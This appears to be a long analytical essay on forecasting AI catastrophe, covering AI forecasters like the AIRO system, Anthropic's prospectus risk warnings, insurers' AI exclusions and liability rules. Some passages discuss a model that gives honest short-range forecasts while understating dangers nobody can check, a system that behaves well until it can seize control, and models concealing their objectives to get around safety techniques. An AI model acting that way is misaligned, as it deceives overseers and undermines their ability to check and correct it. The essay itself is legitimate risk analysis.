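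The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI, which is why the two groups were equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions. Experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected nearly twice as much carbon capture from the air as superforecasters did, and both expected far too much. So the experts predicted faster progress in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. That could mean that AI experts understand their field especially well, or that experts tend to be optimistic about their own technology and progress in AI happened to be fast. Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing will change.

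Not every forecast has underestimated the pace of AI progress. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, although they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. An older Open Philanthropy analysis found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power. According to Todd, most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

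### What the record implies for catastrophe forecasts

An error about the speed of AI progress should change a catastrophe forecast only as much as the forecast depends on speed. If a forecaster shares the median views of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, certainty of rapid progress would raise their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 from 2% to 5%. The surprises of the past 18 months therefore justify an increase of at most three percentage points. The record on test scores and revenue does not justify a jump to Hubinger's level.

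The lesson is even weaker for forecasts about 2100. Both sides of the 2023 debate expected AI to outperform people at most mental work by then but disagreed about what would follow, so a forecaster could correctly predict when AI reaches that point and still be quite wrong about what it does next. The absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle that disagreement either. It counts against anyone who expected systems like today's to be lethal, but Hubinger described existing models as low-risk and was worried about their successors.

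More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he did affirm it, the superforecasters would have been seriously wrong about timing for a second time. Examining their low estimates of extinction would also become more urgent, because the systems those estimates concern would already be in use.

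## AI models that forecast AI catastrophe

On 11 September 2026, three days after Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website on which AI models estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. Harford preferred this project to p(doom). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that models are useful because they can answer far more questions than people without tiring, and can answer them again whenever the news changes.

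### How AIRO produces a number

The launch post and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describe the procedure, which runs every week:

1. The institute takes the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, and allows only one model per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.
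2. Each model does its own research, using software that lets it choose web searches and read what it finds.
3. Each model submits probabilities for dates between six months ahead and 2100, with a short rationale and its main sources.
4. The institute publishes each model's forecasts and the median of the four, which is the average of the middle two.
5. The models also forecast the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead. They then forecast the risks again, assuming a higher or lower score than they expect.

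The headline figures are for a global catastrophe and are not a p(doom), although AIRO also has a question about AI disempowering humanity. The models gave these forecasts on 10 September 2026:

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

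The figures for AI imply that the annual risk rises and then falls. It starts at 0.01% in the first year, averages about 0.14% a year from then until the end of 2030 and about 0.29% a year over the next two decades, and falls to about 0.14% a year after 2050. These rates are approximate because the middle two models may not be the same two at every date.

The 6% for 2050 is three times what the institute's expert panel gave in May and June. Opus 5's estimate of 1.5% was far lower than those of the other three models. GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The other two average 6% and neither can be above 7.5%, so both must have given at least 4.5%.

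That matters because the institute replaces models as better ones appear. If the four forecasts were 1.5%, 6%, 6% and 7.5%, and the institute replaced the model that gave 7.5% with a successor that gave 2%, the median would fall from 6% to 4% even if AI had become no safer. The institute could detect this by running the old model alongside its replacement for a few weeks.

### The evidence that AI can forecast

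The institute also runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data such as share prices, and others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model in October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026.

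Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best AI systems score 68.8. A perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who answered 50% to every question would score 50, so both groups are much closer to guesswork than to perfection. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models without special tuning score a little over 61.

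The systems that reached parity are mostly specialised forecasters, in which a program guides one or more models through a long process of research. AIRO uses none of them. Its models also search the web, but they are general-purpose, and Alexander estimated in November that such models were about six months behind the specialised ones. That gap may soon close, but at launch it was a reason to trust AIRO's models somewhat less than the ForecastBench headline suggested.

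AI systems also took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which was open to people and machines and ended in September 2026 (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). But a season has only about fifty questions (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026), and luck can easily change the order. On 20 August, people still held second and third place. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, compares such results to exhibition matches but no longer thinks anyone can dismiss the machines.

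A separate Metaculus contest matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a lead that chance could easily explain. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the AI systems now answer, so comparing the two groups requires a statistical adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment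 becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also cites a large human lead in the Metaculus contests, but there was no such lead in the two most recent seasons.

Another of Good Judgment's objections is directly relevant to AIRO. On market questions, ForecastBench can give an AI system the current market price, so a system that merely repeated the price would look like a skilled forecaster. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August and, after adjusting for the number tested, found none that clearly beat the price. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI systems. It does leave open how well AI systems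 forecast without a good price to start from. For a catastrophe in 2050, the nearest substitute for a price is a published human estimate, and those estimates have never been corrected against outcomes.

### Rare, distant and conditional events

ForecastBench can put a new system on its main leaderboard 50 days after the system's first forecasts, but AIRO's forecast for 2050 has 24 years to run. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted, some months before the July result, that the questions resolved so far were mostly short-range and had plenty of data. Forecasts of rare events are also harder to check, since it can take over a thousand questions to show that someone exaggerates dangers below 1%.

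Superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more than other forecasters have, so matching their accuracy is less impressive on questions about AI than on questions about elections. AI forecasters have underestimated it too. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance in the summer of 2026 that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it did so in September. AIRO will also test how well the models forecast AI progress. On 10 September, their median forecast for the top score on the capabilities index on 10 March 2027 was 176.

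The conditional forecasts also require the models to judge how AI capabilities affect the risk of catastrophe. Each model assumed a capabilities score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, which it thought only 25% likely to be exceeded. Under that assumption, the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, the combined figure for the four models, also from 10 September. That would raise the 0.47% to about 0.67%.

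About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The people Alexander spoke to there thought that models had improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they were preparing a better test. Until its results are out, there is little reason to rely on the exact figure of 1.42.

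Readers can at least check such forecasts for consistency. Suppose a factor of 1.42 is typical of the faster half of possible outcomes. The slower half, which is equally likely, then needs a factor $x$ that brings the average back to 1:

$$0.5 \times 1.42 + 0.5 \times x = 1$$

This makes $x$ 0.58 and the estimate for slow progress about 0.27%. A model that hardly lowered its forecast for slow progress would probably have misunderstood the question. Passing the check wouldn't make the factor accurate, and even an accurate factor wouldn't show how much a deliberate slowdown would reduce the danger.

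The institute studies that last problem by having AI models forecast games of *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what that decision caused. Nobody can do this with the real world, and skill at forecasting a game may not carry over to it, but the method could show whether models can tell a cause from a coincidence.

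### Are the models repeating what people wrote?

Language models learn from published text, which includes thousands of estimates of the danger from AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) looked for signs that models had learned from these estimates. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models without web access one of the AI Impacts survey questions, about extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances.

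The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% fell between 0% and 70%. The models' explanations included references to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like in 18% of cases. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect human ones. The difference in medians shows that the answers are not a copy of that one survey, but they could easily be a blend of many sources.

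The agreement among 241 models may be weak evidence about the danger. Newer models also agreed more closely than older ones, but instead of knowing more, they might only have been trained by their developers on more of the same text.

AIRO's models can also look up human estimates as they work, and some of the estimates they find will be misreported. The launch post itself describes Dario Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but Amodei gave it as the chance that things go "really, really badly".

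AIRO's launch figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 resemble the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave in the institute's 2022 tournament, which Hadshar summarised. This could be coincidence. If the models had adopted the latest expert figures they could find, three of the four should have given much lower answers for 2050.

A forecaster can sensibly take experts' estimates into account, but it is a problem when someone treats AIRO's forecast as independent of them. An official who averages its 6% with the result of an expert survey may be counting the same experts twice. If panelists start consulting AIRO before they answer, its forecasts and theirs could reinforce each other without anyone learning more about AI.

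Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published ones out of the training data. That would be the cleanest experiment, but it would be expensive. More cheaply, researchers could alter what the models find when they search, showing some copies of a model an invented survey with a median of 2% and others the same survey with a median of 20%. If the first group's estimates were about 6% and the second's about 15%, the number would depend heavily on other people's opinions. If both were about 6%, the invented survey would have had little influence, though earlier training might still have affected the estimates.

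### Forecasting systems like themselves

AIRO is also unusual because its models are forecasting what AI systems like them, or their successors, will do. This might be an advantage. Kauk cites studies in which language models predicted their own behaviour in simple tasks better than other models could, and described habits they had acquired in training. But other work describes this kind of self-knowledge as unreliable, and predicting one's own answer to a simple task is very different from predicting what a more capable successor would do with power over people.

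One of Kauk's results fits the idea that models draw on their own abilities. Expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's answer rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. But price is a crude measure of ability, and the expensive models may instead have absorbed more of what worried people write.

A better test would have several models forecast one model's results on an upcoming safety evaluation, such as one that tests whether it can copy itself to another computer. If the model consistently forecast its own results better than equally capable models with the same information, its self-knowledge would have some value for forecasting. If it did no better, there would be no reason to give its opinion about AI more weight than its opinion about other risks, such as volcanic eruptions.

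The forecasts could also be biased because the models are predicting harm from AI systems like themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic made all four launch models, and a developer's training affects how a model talks about danger. The direction of any bias is unclear, because both companies want customers to trust their products and both have warned about the risks. Comparing a model's forecasts before and after its final stages of training would show how much the developer's choices matter. Researchers could also compare the accuracy of a model's forecasts for AI accidents and other accidents. A model that was accurate about floods and bank failures but regularly underestimated harm from AI, or from its own developer's products, would have a bias worth correcting.

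That test would not catch deliberate deception. A model that pursued aims its developers did not intend might benefit from making people feel safe. It could forecast honestly on short-range questions, which people will soon check, and understate only the dangers that nobody can check in time. AIRO's figures contain no evidence of such deception.

### Smaller harms as a test

AIRO also forecasts smaller harms, including cyber incidents, human-caused epidemics, and incidents in which AI acts against its developers' intentions. It adds up the harm from such incidents and estimates the chance that the total will pass various thresholds. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so economic losses alone can pass it.

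Some of these forecasts can be checked within months or a few years, but events that meet the larger thresholds are still too rare to test the forecasts much. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Although the second rate is five times the first, ten years without such an epidemic would be 97% likely at the lower rate and 86% likely at the higher one.

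Forecasters can learn more from incidents that happen more often. For example, a forecaster might consider two possible worlds. In the mild one, AI causes a billion-dollar accident once a year on average and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2050. In the dangerous one, it causes five such accidents a year on average and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe by then. If the forecaster gives the mild world a 90% probability and the dangerous world 10%, they should put the chance of catastrophe at 2.9%.

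Now four such accidents happen in a year. If accidents are independent, that is about 11 times as likely in the dangerous world as in the mild one, and the forecaster should raise the probability of the dangerous world from 10% to about 56%. The chance of catastrophe becomes

$$0.56 \times 20\% + 0.44 \times 1\% \approx 11.6\%$$

The accidents quadruple the forecast before 2050 arrives, but they are evidence only about which world the forecaster is in. The 20% and the 1% are assumptions that no number of billion-dollar accidents can test. Anyone who uses small harms to test forecasts of large ones has to assume that large harms are more likely in a world with more small ones, and roughly how much more likely.

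Counting the small harms also takes judgement. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance of another pandemic within ten years that kills over a million people. Pandemics had reached a comparable death rate in 12 of the previous 100 years, but those years belonged to only four separate episodes. Counting four episodes gives a 33.5% chance, while counting the 12 years as 12 pandemics gives 72%. With AI, forecasters also have to decide which cyberattacks would have happened without it.

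Small harms might not help predict large ones at all if the two have different causes. Faulty software and careless users may cause most AI accidents, while the catastrophe people fear most would come from a system that seeks control. Such a system would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so a small number of accidents would be poor evidence of safety.

Small disasters can also make large ones less likely. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expected a warning event to lead to protective measures before anything worse happened, much as Three Mile Island changed how regulators approached reactor safety. An accident could then raise a forecast by revealing a danger and lower it by prompting a response. AIRO could ask its models for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 if AI has caused 100,000 deaths by 2030, and if it has not. The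 answers would still be guesses, but critics could see how much each model's forecast of catastrophe depends on whether the smaller harms occur.

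## An AI company's prospectus and the insurers who exclude AI

Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, warning investors that AI might endanger humanity and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage. By then, dozens of insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Beck treated insurers' refusal to cover a danger as evidence that it could not be calculated, so both the warning and the exclusions seem at first to support him.

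### The warnings to investors

Anthropic writes in its SEC filing that people inside the company and other researchers have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers don't build and run it with appropriate safeguards. The concern applies particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with little supervision (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

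Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained after a close reading that existential risk comes up "briefly only in the passive voice". With that wording, Anthropic asserted only that people have raised concerns, which is true whether or not the concerns are justified. Hubinger committed to a probability above 10% in his September post, but Anthropic gave no probability in that sentence or in its warnings about insurance. Nolan mentions Amodei's 10% to 25% in the same article, but that figure comes from Amodei's public statements.

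Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees with people who imagined building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks the danger depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. That is a good reason to state which safeguards an estimate assumes, but not a reason to go without an estimate. The New England fire insurers likewise quoted a mill one rate with an extra pump and a higher rate without it.

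Anthropic wrote that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026). The company added that for a catastrophic incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate ...".

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a much smaller loss, its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic also disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses of other parties without limit.

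Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Many of the warnings are about money, such as contracts for computing power that Anthropic must pay for even if demand falls. Safety appears partly as a commercial problem. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's warning that holding back a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, though the public might welcome the delay. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, wants a second prospectus for AI that covers the risks to everyone other than investors.

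### Why a prospectus gives no odds

American securities rules require a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its size. So Anthropic's lawyers had to form some view of how likely a catastrophe is to decide whether to mention it, but the rules did not require them to publish a number.

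A warning also helps protect the company from lawsuits. Investors who lose money can sue over a false statement or important omission in the prospectus, but they have a weaker case if the company told them about the danger. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include remote dangers and little reason to estimate how likely they are, so the existential warning is poor evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks extinction is.

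Extinction also fits the purpose of these warnings badly. The website The State of AI pointed out before the filing that securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial, so a warning about extinction is "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". The argument for calling it a category error is that extinction would make every investment worthless, so investors couldn't protect themselves by choosing another company over Anthropic. A smaller catastrophe, however, could bankrupt Anthropic and leave its shareholders alive to bear the loss. Lawsuits, new regulations and lost customers would all reduce the value of the shares, and a prospectus is designed to cover these consequences.

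### How far insurers have withdrawn

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. Two other exclusions differ widely in scope. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for the industry, released forms that exclude only generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images and code. Berkley's exclusion, which it calls "absolute", is much broader.

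| Wording | What an insurer can exclude with it | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Verisk's standard forms | Harm from generative AI under general liability policies. One form excludes injury, property damage and offences such as defamation, another excludes only the last of these, and a third applies to products and completed work | Available since January 2026, and each insurer decides whether to use them |
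| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Claims that arise from any actual or alleged use, development or deployment of AI, under policies for company directors, professional mistakes and managers of benefit plans | One insurer's own wording |

Under the Verisk forms, a factory could still be covered for an injury caused by a machine that uses AI only to recognise objects. Under Berkley's wording, a company could lose cover for a shareholder lawsuit because its directors had exaggerated what its AI could do.

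*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year. By April, it says, state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers.

But approval lets an insurer exclude AI without requiring it to. Futurism reported that AIG told the *Financial Times* it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time". Most current business policies were written before generative AI spread, and they are usually read as covering it because they don't exclude it. CSIS expects that to change as policies come up for renewal. The number of filings is therefore a measure of how many insurers want the right to withdraw cover, and can't be used to count the customers who have lost it.

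The incidents that prompted insurers to exclude AI were ordinary business losses, unrelated to extinction. AllMind's *AI is too risky to insure* lists a $110 million lawsuit over a false allegation by Google's AI, a $25 million fraud in which criminals used AI to impersonate an executive, and a chatbot that got a price wrong.

### The insurers' reasons

Insurers give several reasons for their caution, and they support different claims about what can be calculated.

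One reason insurers give for excluding AI is that nobody can see how the systems reach their answers. An insurer at Mosaic, a specialist in cyber risk, called AI "too much of a black box". If that is right, there may be no good basis for a probability, which is the first sense of "incalculable". But part of the problem is that customers know things their insurers don't. CSIS points out that insurers can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safety controls it describes exist. A careless company can then buy cover at the same price as a careful one (adverse selection), and a careful company may become careless once it has cover (moral hazard). An inspector could reduce both problems by checking that the controls exist, which doesn't require understanding the inside of a neural network.

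Inspection would help insurers less where the developer lacks the information too. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result".

Another reason is the lack of past claims, which also concerns the first sense but should matter less over time. Lawsuits over generative AI in the United States rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to figures CSIS cites, and each settlement gives insurers another amount to use in estimating losses. These records may go out of date quickly, though, because claims about chatbots are of little use for judging the risks of agents that can spend money on a company's behalf.

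The most serious reason for excluding AI is correlated loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 10,000 losses at once. The total loss matters more than the number of claims. Hurricane Katrina produced about 1.7 million claims in 2005, and the industry survived. If each of the 10,000 losses were $1 million, insurers would owe $10 billion, far less than they paid after the attacks of September 2001. At $400 million each, they would owe $4 trillion, several times the capital of all American property and casualty insurers.

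Hurricanes are also easier to spread. An insurer knows which of its houses are in Florida and can balance them with houses in Ohio. The AI equivalent would be to balance customers who use different models. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million of cover to each of 10,000 companies, all of which use the same model, and one faulty update would cause every company the full loss. The insurer needs $10 billion in capital. If investors again want 5% a year for risking it, each company has to pay

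$$\frac{0.05 \times \$10 \text{ billion}}{10{,}000} = \$50{,}000$$

on top of the average loss. If the companies were split equally among four models, and no two models ever failed in the same year, the insurer would need only $2.5 billion and the charge would fall to $12,500. But an insurer that doesn't know which models its customers use can't tell which of these positions it is in. Poor information therefore makes correlated losses more expensive to insure, even when it has no effect on the odds of a bad update.

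Correlation doesn't make a loss incalculable in any of the three senses. As with the wooden town, the charge for capital doesn't depend on how well anyone knows the odds.

CSIS also uses a checklist of nine criteria, named after the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner, that the industry has applied to new risks for over forty years. CSIS says generative AI fails three outright because insurers can't establish the largest possible loss, can't estimate how often losses occur, and know too little about their customers. The largest possible loss concerns the second sense of "incalculable", harm without a limit. An insurer can still limit what it promises to pay, as the underwriters of the coronation did, but then someone else bears any loss above that limit.

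None of these reasons concerns the third sense, that the harm cannot be compensated. An insurer promises to pay money, and it can do so even if money does not make up for the harm.

### New policies and public backstops

While some insurers were filing exclusions, others began to sell AI cover. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgages, which it evaluated first. Beazley's underwriters now ask customers standard questions about how they manage AI before offering cover. CSIS puts the top limits of such products at $25 million to $50 million per customer, so at least 30 policies would be needed to pay for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

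Excluding a risk can be a step towards offering new cover for it, as it was for reactors in the 1950s and terrorism after 2001. Cyber insurance followed a similar path, with narrow exclusions in the late 1990s and a separate market in the 2010s. Semafor reported in October 2025 that cyber insurers suffered massive losses at first, then raised prices, narrowed their cover and built better models. Insurers that now exclude AI may want to sell separate cover for it later, at a higher price.

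The leading developers in effect rely on their shareholders for insurance instead of waiting for that market. OpenAI is reportedly insured for up to about $300 million, and by October 2025 it had raised $60 billion from investors, 200 times as much. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay its copyright settlement out of its own funds and was considering using investors' money for future settlements.

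This casts doubt on CSIS's broadest claim, that for many businesses an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited. The claim is plausible for a hospital or a small supplier whose customers insist on proof of insurance, but it is false for the companies building the most capable AI, which have carried on with far less cover than they might need. Exclusions could therefore discourage cautious users of AI more than they discourage its developers.

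CSIS worries mainly that a lack of insurance will slow the adoption of AI, and it made four proposals in September 2026:

- The federal government should keep a database of AI incidents, modelled on the system through which pilots report near misses. This is the cheapest proposal and would provide the data that the others need.
- State insurance regulators should set up a working group with federal officials before the present exclusions become standard.
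- Governments should license independent organisations to check companies' AI controls, and should speed up the standards for those checks.
- Congress should prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic losses, similar to the Price-Anderson Act for reactors, but bring it in by stages.

The database and independent checks would improve insurers' knowledge, and the backstop would supply capital. CSIS is right to treat these separately, since better risk estimates alone did not produce full insurance coverage for reactors. It also mentions the federal terrorism insurance program as a model.

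A backstop on the nuclear model would work differently for AI because there are so few leading developers. After an accident, the owners of all American reactors would together contribute about $15.8 billion. Five AI companies could raise the same amount by contributing about $3.2 billion each. That is a large sum, though Anthropic alone had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The levy would give each company a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety. But $15.8 billion would cover less than 0.4% of a $4 trillion loss, so the largest losses would still require a choice between a much bigger public promise and a cap on what victims can claim.

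### Liability for a disaster that nobody survives

No backstop can help with extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or to receive the money.

An insurer could sell a policy against human extinction for a dollar, hold no capital behind it, and keep every premium as profit, because it would never pay a claim. Beck's test therefore doesn't work for extinction, since whether private companies offer such policies isn't evidence of whether the risk is calculable.

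Liability law has a similar gap. It normally makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. But a court can't collect more than a company and its insurers have, and after extinction it can't collect anything. A company that cares only about money therefore has only as much reason to prevent human extinction as to prevent its own bankruptcy.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts use punitive damages (money added to compensation as a punishment) to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a company caused a smaller accident that could easily have been far worse, it would pay for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did.

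The size of the charge depends on the odds. Suppose a company's carelessness creates a 1 in 10 chance each year of a limited accident and a 1 in 1 million chance of killing everyone. If a life is worth $1 million, 8 billion deaths would cost $8,000 trillion. For the company to face the full average cost, the damages $D$ after a limited accident have to satisfy

$$0.1 \times D = 0.000001 \times \$8{,}000 \text{ trillion}$$

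which makes $D$ $80 billion. A very large company might survive that. But if the yearly chance of extinction were 1%, close to what Hubinger's 10% in a decade implies, $D$ would be $800 trillion, more than all the private wealth in the world. The method works best for people who think extinction very unlikely. At Hubinger's odds, damages could only bankrupt the company, and a government that believed those odds would have better reason to stop the work than to charge for it.

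To set punitive damages, a court would also need a probability of extinction, which forecasters can't agree on, and a price for human life. Beck disputes that either can be calculated. American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the limited accident did $1 billion of harm, an award of $80 billion would almost certainly be too high.

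Compulsory insurance for smaller disasters avoids some of these problems. A company with $10 billion can lose at most $10 billion, even if it does $100 billion of damage. If the law makes it buy $50 billion of cover, its insurer could lose up to that amount, and so has a reason to inspect the company and charge more for bad practices. LawAI, a research institute, explains the benefit with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours' houses but gains nothing from protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the street saves money on every house it covers, so it may profit from investing in precautions that no single owner would.

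This reasoning applies only partly to extinction. The insurer loses no more once the damage passes $50 billion, so it has a financial reason to prevent extinction only insofar as the precautions that prevent a $50 billion accident also prevent extinction. Better security against theft of a model might do both, but tests for ordinary errors might do nothing about a system that behaves well until it can take control. The main advantage of compulsory cover over punitive damages is that insurers can price it using the odds of limited disasters, which may be obtainable, without anyone having to agree on a p(doom). But because it covers only limited disasters, it offers no direct protection against the worst case.

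### Whether the market supports Beck

The prospectus gives Beck some support. A company that profits from a technology told its investors that private insurance might fail, as he would have predicted, and CSIS wants the state to take over the largest losses. The companies causing the danger also keep operating without adequate insurance, which fits his view that industrial societies had quietly abandoned the principle that someone must be able to pay.

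His critics can point out that insurers quickly began to price the risks they were supposed to be avoiding. Underwriters rely on questionnaires and judgement while they wait for statistics, which fits O'Malley's history of fire insurers who managed without actuarial tables. CSIS argues that no one would sell fire insurance without knowing which building materials burn, but O'Malley's history suggests that rough knowledge and small limits can be enough to start with.

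The critics have the better case on ordinary AI liability, because courts can measure the cost of a wrong price or a false allegation, and insurers already cover some of these losses. Beck is right that private insurance is inadequate for a failure that hits thousands of companies at once, but a shortage of capital explains this at least as well as ignorance of the odds. The insurance market provides no evidence about extinction for either side, because an underwriter who refuses to cover a chatbot is worried about next year's lawsuits and would have the same reason to refuse if the chance of extinction were zero.

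## From estimates to decisions: who governs with these numbers

Insurers don't use the chance of extinction to set a price, but governments and AI companies could still use it to decide which AI systems to allow. A probability works as a technique of government, in Foucault's sense, if it passes three tests:

- It defines an object that people can manage.
- It is tied to a programme of action, so that a different number leads to a different action.
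- It distributes authority and responsibility, by settling who judges and who has to act.

Fire insurance rates in nineteenth-century New England passed all three tests. They reflected the danger at a particular mill and fell if the owner added a pump. The insurer judged the danger, and the owner was responsible for it. American regulators' benchmark for reactor core damage also passes all three.

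### Probabilities in the rules for AI

The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, sets out one way to comply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the code treats loss of control over AI as one of these risks.

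Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" from each risk, in numbers, words or both, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. They then compare the estimate with risk tiers they defined beforehand. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that the tiers must be measurable. Companies have to define them by what a model can do, and may also include an estimate of the risk. Because the Code allows estimates in words, a company could call the probability of losing control "low", which is as open to interpretation as the "serious possibility" that Sherman Kent's analysts agreed on.

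The code does mention "probability distributions" in one place, where it requires companies to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. Companies may use forecasts and surveys for this. These estimates are forecasts of AI progress, and events can prove them wrong within a few years.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report certain incidents in which they lose control of a model. Under the law, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material" and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't give a minimum probability.

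The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement among experts about the likelihood of losing control of AI and gives no probability of its own. Another review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), grades the evidence in words, as "weak plausibility". It warns that this grade reflects how immature the tests are and doesn't mean the risk is low, though a hurried official could easily read it that way.

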